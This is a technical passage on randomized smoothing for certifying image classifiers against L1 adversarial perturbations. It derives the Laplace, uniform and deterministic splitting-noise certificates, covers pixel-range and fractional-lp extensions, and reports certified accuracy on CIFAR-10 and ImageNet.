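Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The L1 guarantee for this classifier depends only on the noise and on how often the network returns each class. Unlike the methods described so far, randomized smoothing does not follow the L1 ball through the network's layers, so the network can have any architecture.

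For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network, called the base classifier, is most likely to return on x plus random noise. The base classifier returns that class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. If an attacker moves x to a nearby x′, the noisy copies of x′ have almost the same distribution as the noisy copies of x. The base classifier must therefore return each class with similar probability on both, even if it behaves erratically on individual copies. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still be easy to fool.

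### From votes to a certified radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed this approach for Gaussian noise and L2 perturbations and certified 49% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, followed the same procedure for L1:

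1. Draw 64 noisy copies of the input and let A be the class that the base classifier returns most often.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them the base classifier assigns to A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from this count, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, convert it to a radius with the formula for the chosen noise. Otherwise, issue no certificate.

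Step 3 usually uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get class A, the bound is about 0.897, slightly below the observed share of 0.9. Step 2 needs new copies because step 1 picked A for its high count on the old ones. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the count in step 2 will almost always be too low for a certificate, so the mistake reduces the number of certified inputs without making the certificates less reliable.

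The procedure uses 1 − p_A as an upper bound on p_B instead of estimating p_B separately. This is the worst case, in which a single other class gets all the remaining probability, and it requires only one statistical bound. Levine and Feizi point out that the procedure cannot certify any input with p_A of 1/2 or less, even if A is far ahead of every other class. Some correctly classified images therefore have no certificate at any radius.

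Sampling also takes most of the computing time. According to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, tight bounds typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. (The "Laplace bridge" in their title is an approximation for L2 certificates and has nothing to do with Laplace noise.)

### The Laplace certificate

Laplace noise with scale b adds an independent random number t to each coordinate, with a density proportional to e^(−|t|/b). The standard deviation is √2·b. Multiplying the densities of all the coordinates shows that a noisy copy z of the input x has a density proportional to

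e^(−‖z − x‖₁/b)

The density depends only on the L1 distance between z and x, which is why this noise suits L1 attacks.

Suppose an attacker moves x to a point x′ at L1 distance r. By the triangle inequality, the L1 distances from any point z to x and x′ differ by at most r, so the Laplace density at z changes by a factor of at most e^(r/b). The probability of any event therefore changes by at most the same factor.

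The event that matters is that the base classifier returns something other than A. Its probability is 1 − p_A around x, so it is at most e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A) around x′. As long as this is below 1/2, A keeps its majority. Solving for r gives

certified L1 radius = −b·log(2(1 − p_A))

where log is the natural logarithm. For p_A = 0.9 the radius is 1.61b, and for p_A = 0.99 it is 3.91b.

The certified radius t is the largest that can be proved from p_A alone. One base classifier that shows this returns A unless the first coordinate exceeds x₁ + t. Laplace noise exceeds t with probability ½·e^(−t/b) = 1 − p_A, so this classifier returns A with probability p_A when noise is added to x. Raising the first coordinate of x by t moves the input onto the threshold. The noise then falls on either side with equal probability, and A loses its majority.

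The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst base classifier for any noise. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes it as a classifier that returns A on noisy inputs that are likely around x but unlikely around x′. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, give a greedy procedure for constructing it. The procedure sorts the noisy inputs by the ratio of their density around x to their density around x′, then assigns A from the highest ratio down until the total probability of A around x reaches p_A. No base classifier with the same p_A has a lower probability of A around x′. With Laplace noise and a change to one coordinate, the ratio depends only on that coordinate, so the procedure produces the threshold classifier above.

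### From differential privacy to the tight bound

The density-ratio argument comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to release statistics about a database without revealing much about any single record. A randomized computation is differentially private if a small change to the database can change the probability of any output by only a limited factor. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Any computation on a differentially private output is also differentially private, so the layers after the noise cannot weaken the guarantee. This made the paper's method, PixelDP, the first certified defence that worked on a large ImageNet network.

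PixelDP can also add the noise after an early layer. The noise must then grow in proportion to the Lipschitz factor of the preceding layers, so the developer has to limit that factor during training.

Lecuyer and colleagues applied the probability limit twice, once to the winner and once to the runner-up. With Laplace noise on the input, an L1 change of r can divide p_A by at most e^(r/b) and multiply p_B by at most the same factor. The winner stays ahead if p_A > e^(2r/b)·p_B, which gives

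certified L1 radius = (b/2)·log(p_A/p_B)

With two classes, this radius is 1.10b instead of 1.61b at p_A = 0.9, and 2.30b instead of 3.91b at p_A = 0.99. It is smaller because the limit on its own does not include the constraint that the two probabilities sum to 1. When p_B rises from 0.1 to 0.3, p_A falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but the limit would let it fall to 0.3.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. At one end of the family, the measure is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is r/b for Laplace noise. Their certificate is

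certified L1 radius = −b·log(1 − p_A + p_B)

A short calculation gives the same formula. Around x′, the classes other than A have a total probability of at most e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A), so A has a probability of at least 1 − e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A). The runner-up has a probability of at most e^(r/b)·p_B. A's lower bound exceeds the runner-up's upper bound whenever r is below the radius in the formula. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to −b·log(2(1 − p_A)).

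Yang and colleagues credit the tight two-class radius to Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019), and Li and colleagues note that their bound is tight in the two-class case. With more classes, the privacy formula can give a larger radius than the Rényi formula. For p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the radii are 0.90b and 0.69b. Both formulas are sound, so a user with bounds on both probabilities could take the larger radius. The standard procedure bounds only p_A and would certify 0.22b for the same input.

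### The uniform certificate

Uniform noise adds an independent number, drawn uniformly from [−λ, λ], to each coordinate of the input. The noisy copies of x are then distributed uniformly over a cube of side 2λ centred at x, and those of x′ over an identical cube centred at x′. The density is the same for both inputs where the cubes overlap, so only the parts outside the overlap can make the smoothed classifier's class probabilities differ between x and x′.

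If the attacker changes coordinate i by δᵢ, the two cubes share a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) of their width in that direction. The overlap therefore has a share of each cube's volume equal to

(1 − |δ₁|/(2λ)) · (1 − |δ₂|/(2λ)) · … ≥ 1 − ‖δ‖₁/(2λ)

provided that no coordinate moves by more than 2λ. A noisy copy thus lands outside the overlap with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). The average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by no more than this probability, so the average is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in L1. The rule margin / (2c) from the discussion of Lipschitz certificates then gives

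certified L1 radius = λ·(p_A − p_B)

or λ·(2p_A − 1) when a single rival has all the remaining probability. Lee and colleagues derived the two-class form, and Levine and Feizi proved the more general Lipschitz statement.

For example, let λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.8. If the attacker changes one coordinate by 0.8, the cubes around x and x′ overlap in 60% of their volume. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the rival class everywhere outside the cube around x and on a part of the overlap that makes up 10% of each cube's volume. Class A then has 90% of the cube around x but only 60% − 10% = 50% of the cube around x′, so the two classes tie at x′.

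Spreading the same budget over several coordinates leaves a larger overlap. Two changes of 0.4 leave an overlap of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so A has a probability of at least 54% around x′. A hundred changes of 0.008 leave an overlap of 67%, so A has a probability of at least 57%. The most damaging attack on uniform smoothing is therefore at a corner of the L1 ball, where the whole budget goes to one coordinate, as it is for a linear classifier.

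Lee and colleagues presented this certificate as a warm-up example and called its radius inadequate because it can never exceed λ. They did not test it for L1, but Yang and colleagues did a year later and obtained the best L1 results published by then. Levine and Feizi later kept the constant 1/(2λ) but replaced the added noise with splitting noise, which can be made deterministic.

### The two radii at equal noise levels

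The scales λ and b are not directly comparable, so Yang and colleagues match the noise types by standard deviation. Uniform noise with λ = 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. Laplace noise has the same standard deviation at b = 0.41.

Yang and colleagues also prove a formula that covers both Laplace and uniform noise. If the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution with a log-concave density, the tight L1 radius is the value that the noise in one coordinate stays below with probability p_A. The worst base classifier again depends on a single coordinate. The formula also gives an L1 radius for Gaussian noise, which is the standard deviation times the p_A quantile of the standard normal distribution.

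| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.54 |

Uniform noise gives a larger radius than Laplace noise up to a p_A of about 0.94. When p_A is just above 1/2, the radius is 2.45 times as large. Above about 0.94, Laplace noise gives the larger radius because it has tails. Some noisy copies land far from x, so a base classifier that returns A on nearly all of them must return A over a wide region. Uniform noise never shifts any coordinate by more than λ, so it gives no information about the classifier's output beyond that range.

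A developer can certify a radius of 2 with Laplace noise by keeping b at 0.41 and training a network to reach a p_A of at least 0.996. With uniform noise at λ = 4, the network only needs a p_A of 0.75. However, this uniform noise changes each pixel by up to four times its full range, and one cannot calculate from the formulas alone how often a network will recognise an image through that much noise.

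### In what sense a cube is the best shape

Suppose the noise is uniform over a region S of volume 1, and the attacker moves the input a small distance r along one coordinate axis. S moves with it and covers a thin new layer, whose volume is r times the area of S's projection along that axis. A rival class can gain at most this much probability. An L1 attacker does best at a corner of the ball, by moving the input along the axis with the largest projection. The best region of a given volume therefore minimizes the largest such projection.

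A cube of volume 1 has axis shadows of area 1, and no other region of volume 1 has a smaller largest shadow, because the product of the region's axis shadows is at least 1 by the Loomis-Whitney inequality (1949). In three dimensions, the axis shadows have area 1.21 for a round ball of volume 1 and 1.65 for an octahedron of volume 1, which is the shape of the L1 ball. When p_A is just above 1/2, the certified radius is p_A − 1/2 divided by the largest shadow, so the round ball gives a radius 17% smaller than the cube's and the octahedron gives one 39% smaller. As the dimension grows, the shadows approach 1.65 for the round ball and 2.72 for the L1 ball.

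The best noise against L1 attacks has the shape of an L∞ ball, which is a cube. The cube's faces are perpendicular to the axes, so moving it along an axis exposes only one face. Moving an L1 ball the same way exposes half of its surface, because its corners lie on the axes and all its faces slope.

Yang and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers noise of varying density. Any symmetric noise density that meets mild smoothness conditions can be rearranged so that its contours are cubes enclosing the same volumes as the original contours. For inputs with p_A just above 1/2, the rearranged noise gives the largest L1 radius of all such densities with those volumes. Yang and colleagues call the best contour for a given attack norm its Wulff crystal, after George Wulff, who described the shapes that minimise a crystal's surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a cube for L1 attacks and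 a ball for L2 attacks.

The theorem applies only near p_A = 1/2. It does not extend to p_A = 0.99, where the table above shows a radius of 1.60 for Laplace noise and only 0.98 for uniform noise. The theorem also holds the contour volumes fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues match standard deviations in their experiments. At equal standard deviation, uniform noise still gives a larger radius near p_A = 1/2, by a factor of 1.38 over Gaussian noise and 2.45 over Laplace noise.

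The theorem also does not favor uniform noise over other densities with cubic contours. Another such density is proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/λ), and its certified L1 radius is at least 2dλ(p_A − 1/2). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this formula agrees with the one for uniform noise to within 0.1% when the standard deviations match. That fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, where other densities with cubic contours matched uniform noise but never beat it. Noise without cubic contours did worse, whether its tails were heavy or light, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the shape of the contours matters more than the tails.

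### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Yang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both standard convolutional networks. Unless the table names another method, they trained with noise augmentation, using noisy images with the correct labels. They certified every network with 100,000 samples per image and a failure probability of 0.1%. The Laplace rows come from their replication of Teng, Lee and Yuan's method.

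| Data set and noise | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, stability training and pre-training | 74% | 62% | 48% | 40% | 33% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
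| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform, stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |

With the same training, replacing Laplace noise with uniform noise raises certified accuracy at radius 2 from 16% to 43% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 42% on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues also plotted results for Gaussian noise, which were significantly lower than those for uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, they report an advantage of more than 30 percentage points over earlier work at radii of 1.5 and above, but this compares their best training method with Laplace smoothing under plain noise augmentation. The change of noise alone accounts for 27 points at radius 2 and 15 points at radius 4.

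Stability training, which Li and colleagues introduced to this kind of certification, penalizes differences between the network's outputs on noisy and clean versions of an image. At large radii, it matters about as much as the choice of noise. On ImageNet at radius 4, switching from Laplace to uniform noise adds 11 points, and stability training adds another 14. Pre-training on a reduced version of ImageNet adds up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 at the radii shown. Yang and colleagues obtained similar gains from 500,000 extra images that another network had labelled.

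The figures in each row come from more than one network, because Yang and colleagues trained networks at many noise levels and report the best one for each radius. They tried standard deviations up to 3.5 for noise with cubic contours, such as uniform noise, but only up to 1.5 for the other types. The wider range may have helped uniform noise at radii of 3 and 4, which it can certify only if λ is larger than the radius. The wider range cannot explain the gaps at radii of 2 or less, which uniform noise can certify within the narrower range.

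Smoothing certifies more than bound propagation at small radii and works on far larger images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best result for the corner-based solver Simplex Verify was 59.4%, compared with 70% to 74% for smoothing, though the networks and test images were different. However, Simplex Verify's proofs are deterministic and apply to an ordinary network that needs only one run per prediction.

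### Why networks learn better with uniform noise

The larger radius for a given p_A explains only part of uniform noise's advantage. Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with other networks, keeping the standard deviation of the noise the same. With a fully connected network, accuracy without an attack was the same for all three noise types. Uniform noise still gave the highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin, because only the radius formula differed in its favor. With AlexNet, an early convolutional network, uniform noise also gave much higher accuracy without an attack, and with the Wide ResNet the difference was larger still. They concluded that most of the improvement in their main results came from how well the network learns under each type of noise.

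They then tested whether the effect depends on the pixel axes, using a fixed rotation of the 3,072-dimensional input space that mixes all the pixel values. Rotating only the noise eliminated the advantage in training accuracy, while rotating only the images reduced it.

The result for rotated noise probably arises because a typical rotation makes the noise in each pixel a weighted sum of thousands of independent values, which is close to Gaussian whichever noise type the experimenter started with. The network then receives nearly the same noise in every case. The other result suggests that bounded noise in each coordinate makes learning somewhat easier even on scrambled images, and that convolutional layers amplify this benefit on ordinary images. Neither effect is part of the theory of noise shapes, so the experiments are weaker evidence for the cube theorem than they appear from the accuracy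 figures alone.

Training and certification also have to use matching noise. In tests without an attack, at a noise standard deviation of 0.5, each network was most accurate on the type of noise it had trained on. Lin and colleagues report that, for Gaussian noise and L2, certified accuracy drops sharply if the network has trained only on clean images. The formulas hold for any base classifier, but an off-the-shelf network's p_A is usually too low to give a useful radius.

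### What more information about the network can add

The uniform and Laplace radii are tight only when p_A is all that is known about the base classifier. The worst cases, such as a classifier that depends on a single pixel, are very different from a trained image network. A certificate that used more information about the base classifier could rule out these cases and give a larger certified radius for the same smoothed classifier.

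*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats certification as an optimisation over the set of functions that the base classifier could be. If this set contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, then for Laplace noise and high p_A, the lowest possible probability of A after an L1 change of r is 1 − e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A). Setting this to 1/2 gives the known radius, so the benefit of the framework for L1 is its generality. Certifying a larger radius would require further information about the network to narrow the set of functions.

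One such fact is how the network behaves under other kinds of noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses a generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma, in which the worst-case base classifier must match the measured probabilities under several noise distributions. The extra distributions only provide information, so the smoothed classifier and its predictions stay the same.

For L1 attacks on uniform smoothing, sampling from a larger cube can expose the worst classifier in low dimensions but not in high ones. In the cube example, this classifier returns the rival class in a layer just outside the cube around x. With λ = 1 and an attack of 0.8 on one coordinate, the larger cube needs a half-width of 1.8 to contain all the noisy copies of x′. The layer takes up 12% of this larger cube in two dimensions, but only 0.1% in ten. In 3,072 dimensions, its share is too small to detect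 by sampling.

The gradient of the smoothed score also provides information. Mohapatra and colleagues (2020) used it with Gaussian noise, in a method that Levine and Feizi list among the earlier L1 smoothing work. Under this noise, a classifier that depends on a single pixel has a large partial derivative for that pixel, so a small measured gradient rules out such a classifier. Gaussian smoothing also limits how fast the gradient can change, so a measurement at x gives information about nearby inputs.

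Uniform noise has no such limit. In the cube example, the mistakes around x can lie well inside the cube, and the region where the classifier returns A can extend slightly beyond the cube's faces. The smoothed score is then constant near x, so its gradient there is zero, but it starts to fall at the maximum rate after the attacker moves a short distance. A gradient measured at x therefore cannot improve the uniform certificate.

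Collecting more information takes more computation. Yang and colleagues report that a "full-information" method by Dvijotham and colleagues, which measures many statistics of the base classifier's outputs, is 100 times slower than methods that use only p_A. The range of the pixel values, however, is known in advance. Voracek and Hein (2023) use this range in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* to obtain significantly better L1 certificates.

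## Deterministic smoothing and certificates that use the pixel range

Uniform smoothing estimates its vote by sampling, so its certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also covers inputs outside the pixel range. Levine and Feizi replaced the added noise with splitting noise, so the vote can be computed exactly with a few hundred or a few thousand runs of the network. Voracek and Hein kept the usual noise and used the pixel range to derive larger certified radii.

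### Splitting noise

Splitting noise cuts the range of each pixel value at a random threshold and keeps only which piece contains the value. For pixel value xᵢ, the method draws a threshold sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. If sᵢ is below 1, it cuts [0,1] into two pieces, and the method replaces xᵢ with the midpoint of the piece containing it. If sᵢ is 1 or more, there is no cut, and the method replaces xᵢ with 0.5 regardless of its value.

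With λ = 1 and a pixel value of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 puts the value in the lower piece, from 0 to 0.5, so the network receives 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 puts it in the upper piece, and the network receives 0.6. With a threshold of 1.4, the network receives 0.5. When λ is below 0.5, the cuts repeat at intervals of 2λ and split the range into more pieces, but the argument below is unchanged.

Suppose an attacker changes x to x + δ, and apply the same thresholds to both images.

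1. Pixel i gets the same replacement in both images unless its threshold falls between the old value and the new one. This happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ), or less if λ is small and the change spans more than one cut.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the union bound. The two noisy images therefore differ with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).
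3. If the noisy images are identical, the network returns the same score for both. If they differ, a score between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1. The average score therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

The smoothed score is thus 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in L1, and the certified radius is λ·(p_A − p_B), both the same as for uniform noise. The difference is in step 2, where the union bound holds however the thresholds of different pixels are related. Each threshold has to be uniform on its own, but they can all depend on a single random number.

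### One shared shift instead of independent thresholds

Pixel values in image files are multiples of 1/q, with q = 255. Levine and Feizi place the thresholds halfway between adjacent values, which leaves 2λq possible thresholds for each pixel. Changing a pixel by δᵢ crosses exactly q·|δᵢ| of them, so the same proof applies.

With independent thresholds, an exact average would still be out of reach. At λ = 1 there are 510 thresholds per pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives more than 10^8,000 combinations. Levine and Feizi instead link the thresholds:

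sᵢ = (s + vᵢ) mod 2λ

The offsets vᵢ are fixed pseudorandom numbers, chosen once at training time and stored with the network. Only the shared shift s varies. As s runs through its 2λq values, every pixel's threshold takes each of its possible values exactly once, so each threshold is still uniformly distributed. At λ = 1, running the network on 510 noisy images gives the exact average. Levine and Feizi call the method Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise (DSSN).

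Setting all the offsets to zero would also satisfy the proof, but it would ruin the classifier at high noise. All the thresholds would then exceed 1 together in a fraction (2λ − 1)/(2λ) of cases, so the network would receive a plain grey image. At λ = 6.06, the highest noise level in the experiments, this would happen in 92% of cases. The remaining cases can add at most 1/(2λ) to the margin, so the certified radius cannot exceed 0.5 unless the grey image already favours the image's class. With varied offsets, each noisy image contains information about roughly 250 of the 3,072 values, and the selection changes with each shift.

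Earlier deterministic smoothing methods for norm-bounded attacks either restricted the base classifier or took time exponential in the number of inputs. DSSN works with any base classifier. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker's image also uses steps of 1/255, as any saved image file does. For an input between the steps, such as a raw sensor reading, a change of barely more than half a step can cross a threshold. Counting these crossings shows that the guarantee still holds within half the certified radius.

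### Why the same trick fails for added noise

Unlike splitting noise, uniform noise cannot share one random number across pixels, even though at λ = 0.5 the two give each pixel the same distribution apart from a change of scale. Levine and Feizi show this with a two-coordinate counterexample.

Suppose we add the same number, drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5], to both coordinates, and the base classifier returns 1 if the first noisy coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The inputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.4 apart in L1. The noise doesn't change the difference between the coordinates, which is 0.6 for the first input and 0.2 for the second, so the average score falls from 1 to 0. The certificate for λ = 0.5 would allow a fall of at most 0.4.

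A shared splitting threshold does not have this problem. The noisy versions of the two inputs differ only when the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.4, which happens with probability 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, both inputs become (0.75, 0.25). Added noise preserves the exact difference between the coordinates, so a classifier can always use it to tell the inputs apart, whereas splitting noise makes the inputs identical 60% of the time.

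### Certified accuracy and running time

Levine and Feizi repeated the uniform-noise experiments of Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, matching the original conditions as closely as they could. Their results are within 1.5 percentage points of the originals. Each entry below is the highest certified accuracy at that radius across 15 noise levels.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
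| Uniform noise | 70.54% | 58.43% | 43.16% | 25.98% | 17.12% |
| Uniform noise, stability training | 71.09% | 60.36% | 47.08% | 38.55% | 27.12% |
| DSSN | 72.25% | 63.07% | 51.33% | 42.66% | 33.64% |
| DSSN, stability training | 71.23% | 61.04% | 49.39% | 42.67% | 36.46% |

With the better training variant of each method, DSSN's certified accuracy is 63.07% at radius 1, compared with 60.36% for uniform noise, and 36.46% at radius 4, compared with 27.12%. Stability training always improves certified accuracy for uniform noise, but lowers it for DSSN at radii below 3.

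DSSN can improve certified accuracy at radius 4 without lowering accuracy on unperturbed images. Without stability training, the DSSN network has a clean accuracy of 65.40% and a certified accuracy of 33.64%, compared with 57.49% and 27.12% for the best uniform-noise network at that radius.

With pre-training on a reduced ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 74% at the smallest radius, 0.5, which is above every figure in the table. At radii from 1 to 4, DSSN certifies more than their pre-trained networks without using outside data.

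Levine and Feizi tested three noise levels on ImageNet, and DSSN did better than uniform noise at all of them, with and without stability training. Yang and colleagues reported higher figures than DSSN at radius 1 (55%) and radius 2 (48%), but they chose the best of many noise levels for each radius.

DSSN is also much faster than the sampling procedure. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, it needs about 3,100 runs of the network per image, compared with 100,000 for sampling. Levine and Feizi measured 0.41 seconds per image for DSSN and 13.44 seconds for uniform noise on the same GPU. The number of DSSN runs is proportional to λ, so the advantage is greater at lower noise levels.

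### Exact averaging and a simpler noisy image

DSSN differs from uniform smoothing in computing the averages exactly and in giving the network a different kind of noisy image. Either difference could raise certified accuracy. To separate their effects, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds, using the same sampling procedure as for uniform noise.

At the lowest noise level, the three methods performed about equally well, with uniform noise and stability training slightly ahead of DSSN. At intermediate levels, independent splitting noise performed much like uniform noise, while DSSN outperformed both. Levine and Feizi attribute this gain to exact averaging. At high levels, most of the improvement came from switching from uniform noise to independent splitting noise, so the noisy images matter more at those levels.

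Exact averaging helps mainly because it gives p_B as well as p_A. With 100,000 samples, the statistical error in p_A is usually well below one percentage point, but the sampling procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A. If p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, it certifies at most 0.2λ, while DSSN certifies 0.5λ. DSSN can also certify an input with p_A = 0.45 if every other class scores lower. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect, because the DSSN network also trains on noise with fixed offsets and might learn those patterns better than independent noise.

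The advantage of the noisy images comes from how each method represents a pixel whose original value it hides. Suppose λ = 1.5, so uniform noise can turn a pixel value between 0 and 1 into anything from −1.5 to 2.5. Each noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely whatever the original value was, so it carries no information about the original. Two thirds of all noisy values fall in that interval. Splitting noise also hides the original value two thirds of the time, but it always represents a hidden value by 0.5, so the network has to learn to ignore one number instead of an interval that widens with λ.

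A fixed rule converts independent uniform noise exactly into the independent form of splitting noise. For each pixel, it maps every noisy value in the uninformative interval to 0.5 and rescales the values on either side. Images with either kind of noise therefore contain the same useful information, and the difference in accuracy comes from how well the network learns to extract it. Levine and Feizi tested a trained denoising layer in front of the network, but the accuracy gap persisted.

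### Larger radii from the pixel range

An attacked image has to stay in [0,1]^d, because a system could immediately detect one that didn't. Croce and Hein built this restriction into their L1 attack, and Voracek and Hein later applied it to smoothing, with certification formulae that leave the classifier and the noise unchanged.

For uniform noise, the effect of the pixel range follows from the overlap between the cubes of noisy copies around x and x + δ, which is the product of the factors 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ). The ordinary radius allows for an attacker who puts the whole budget on one coordinate, but inside the pixel range no value can change by more than 1. An attacker with a budget of 4 therefore has to change at least four values. Two factors with a fixed sum have the smallest product when they are as unequal as possible, so the best remaining attack spends as much as it can on each value before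 moving to the next. If the image has enough pure black or white values, a whole-number budget R leaves an overlap of

(1 − 1/(2λ))^R

instead of 1 − R/(2λ). Class A keeps its majority as long as the overlap is at least 3/2 − p_A. The table gives the p_A that each formula requires at λ = 6.06.

| L1 radius | p_A needed without the pixel range | p_A needed with the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
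| 2 | 0.665 | 0.658 |
| 4 | 0.830 | 0.791 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.903 |
| 8 | impossible | 0.998 |

The images that gain at a given radius are those whose p_A lies between the two columns. At radius 4, for example, an image with p_A = 0.8 becomes certifiable. The ordinary formula cannot certify a radius above λ, but using the pixel range removes that limit. An image with even one pure black or white value gains nothing below radius 1, because an attacker can put the whole budget on that value. An image with only intermediate values starts to gain at a slightly smaller radius, since none of its values can change by the full range. No image gains at a radius of 0.5 or less, because every value can move by at least 0.5 in one direction.

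The calculation uses the pixel range only after the votes have been counted, so the classifier can stay the same. A developer who has saved the original image, λ and the lower bound on p_A can compute larger certified radii without running the network again.

Laplace noise benefits from the pixel range for a similar reason. An attacker who changes one coordinate by r raises the density of noisy copies by the full factor e^(r/b) everywhere beyond the new value. If the pixel range forces the attacker to split r between two coordinates, the full factor applies only where both noisy coordinates lie beyond their new values, and this region has half as much probability under the noise around x. The ordinary Laplace radius is therefore based on a more damaging attack than the pixel range allows.

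DSSN gains almost nothing from restricting pixels to their valid range. Its thresholds share one shift, so an attacker can choose pixels whose thresholds cross their values at different shifts. No shift then affects more than one of these pixels, so their probabilities add up to the full ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) even though every pixel stays in range. A colour image has thousands of values with different offsets, so the attacker has many suitable pixels.

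Which method certifies a larger radius therefore depends on the image. Suppose both methods have λ = 6.06 and the same class probabilities, and the sampling procedure bounds only p_A. Consider an image with many black or white values. If p_A = 0.75 and p_B = 0.1, DSSN certifies a radius of 3.9, and uniform noise with the pixel range certifies 3.4. If p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, DSSN certifies 5.5, and uniform noise with the pixel range certifies 6.9.

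### Budgets that make small changes expensive

Splitting noise also extends to attack budgets that limit the sum of |δᵢ|^p, for an exponent p between 0 and 1. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, describe attacks under these budgets as soft versions of an attack on a few pixels. With p = 1/2, changing a pixel value from black to white adds 1 to the sum, and changing it by 0.01 adds 0.1. A budget of 4 therefore allows four full changes or 40 changes of 0.01, whereas an L1 budget of 4 allows 400 changes of 0.01.

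The extension makes the distance between cuts, Λ = 2λ, random as well. For a fixed Λ, the probability that a cut separates two values rises linearly with the distance between them until it reaches 1, then stays there. Averaging over several choices of Λ gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. Levine and Feizi prove that a suitable distribution of Λ can reproduce any smooth, increasing, concave curve that starts at 0 and never exceeds 1.

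To make the smoothed scores 1/α-Lipschitz in the sum of |δᵢ|^p, with α at least 1, the method must separate two pixel values that differ by δᵢ with probability |δᵢ|^p/α. It leaves a pixel's range uncut with probability 1 − 1/α, uses a width of 1 with probability p/α, and otherwise, with probability (1 − p)/α, draws a width Λ between 0 and 1 from a density proportional to Λ^(p−1). For p = 1/2 and two values 0.25 apart, widths of up to 0.25 always separate the values and contribute 0.25/α to the separation probability. Wider ones separate them only some of the time and contribute another 0.25/α. The total is 0.5/α, as required, since √0.25 = 0.5. As before, the union bound sums the separation probabilities over the pixels.

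The widths have unequal probabilities, so the shared shift is harder to construct. Levine and Feizi solve a mixed-integer program to find a distribution that has a fixed number of equally likely cases and never exceeds the target curve. They then cycle through these cases with a different offset for each pixel. Using one random width for the whole image is simpler but gave worse results. The network also must receive both ends of each piece, because the midpoint no longer determines the width.

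They compared the method with L1 certificates converted by norm inequalities, using up to 18,000 runs per image. The radii below are the budgets raised to the power 1/p, and each entry is the better result from two training variants on CIFAR-10.

| Exponent p | Radius | Full changes it allows | Converted L1 certificate | Variable widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 3 | 42.69% | 56.74% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 6 | 28.70% | 42.26% |
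| 1/2 | 80 | 8 | 6.98% | 16.28% |
| 1/3 | 360 | 7 | 24.75% | 44.11% |
| 1/3 | 720 | 8 | 6.07% | 20.84% |

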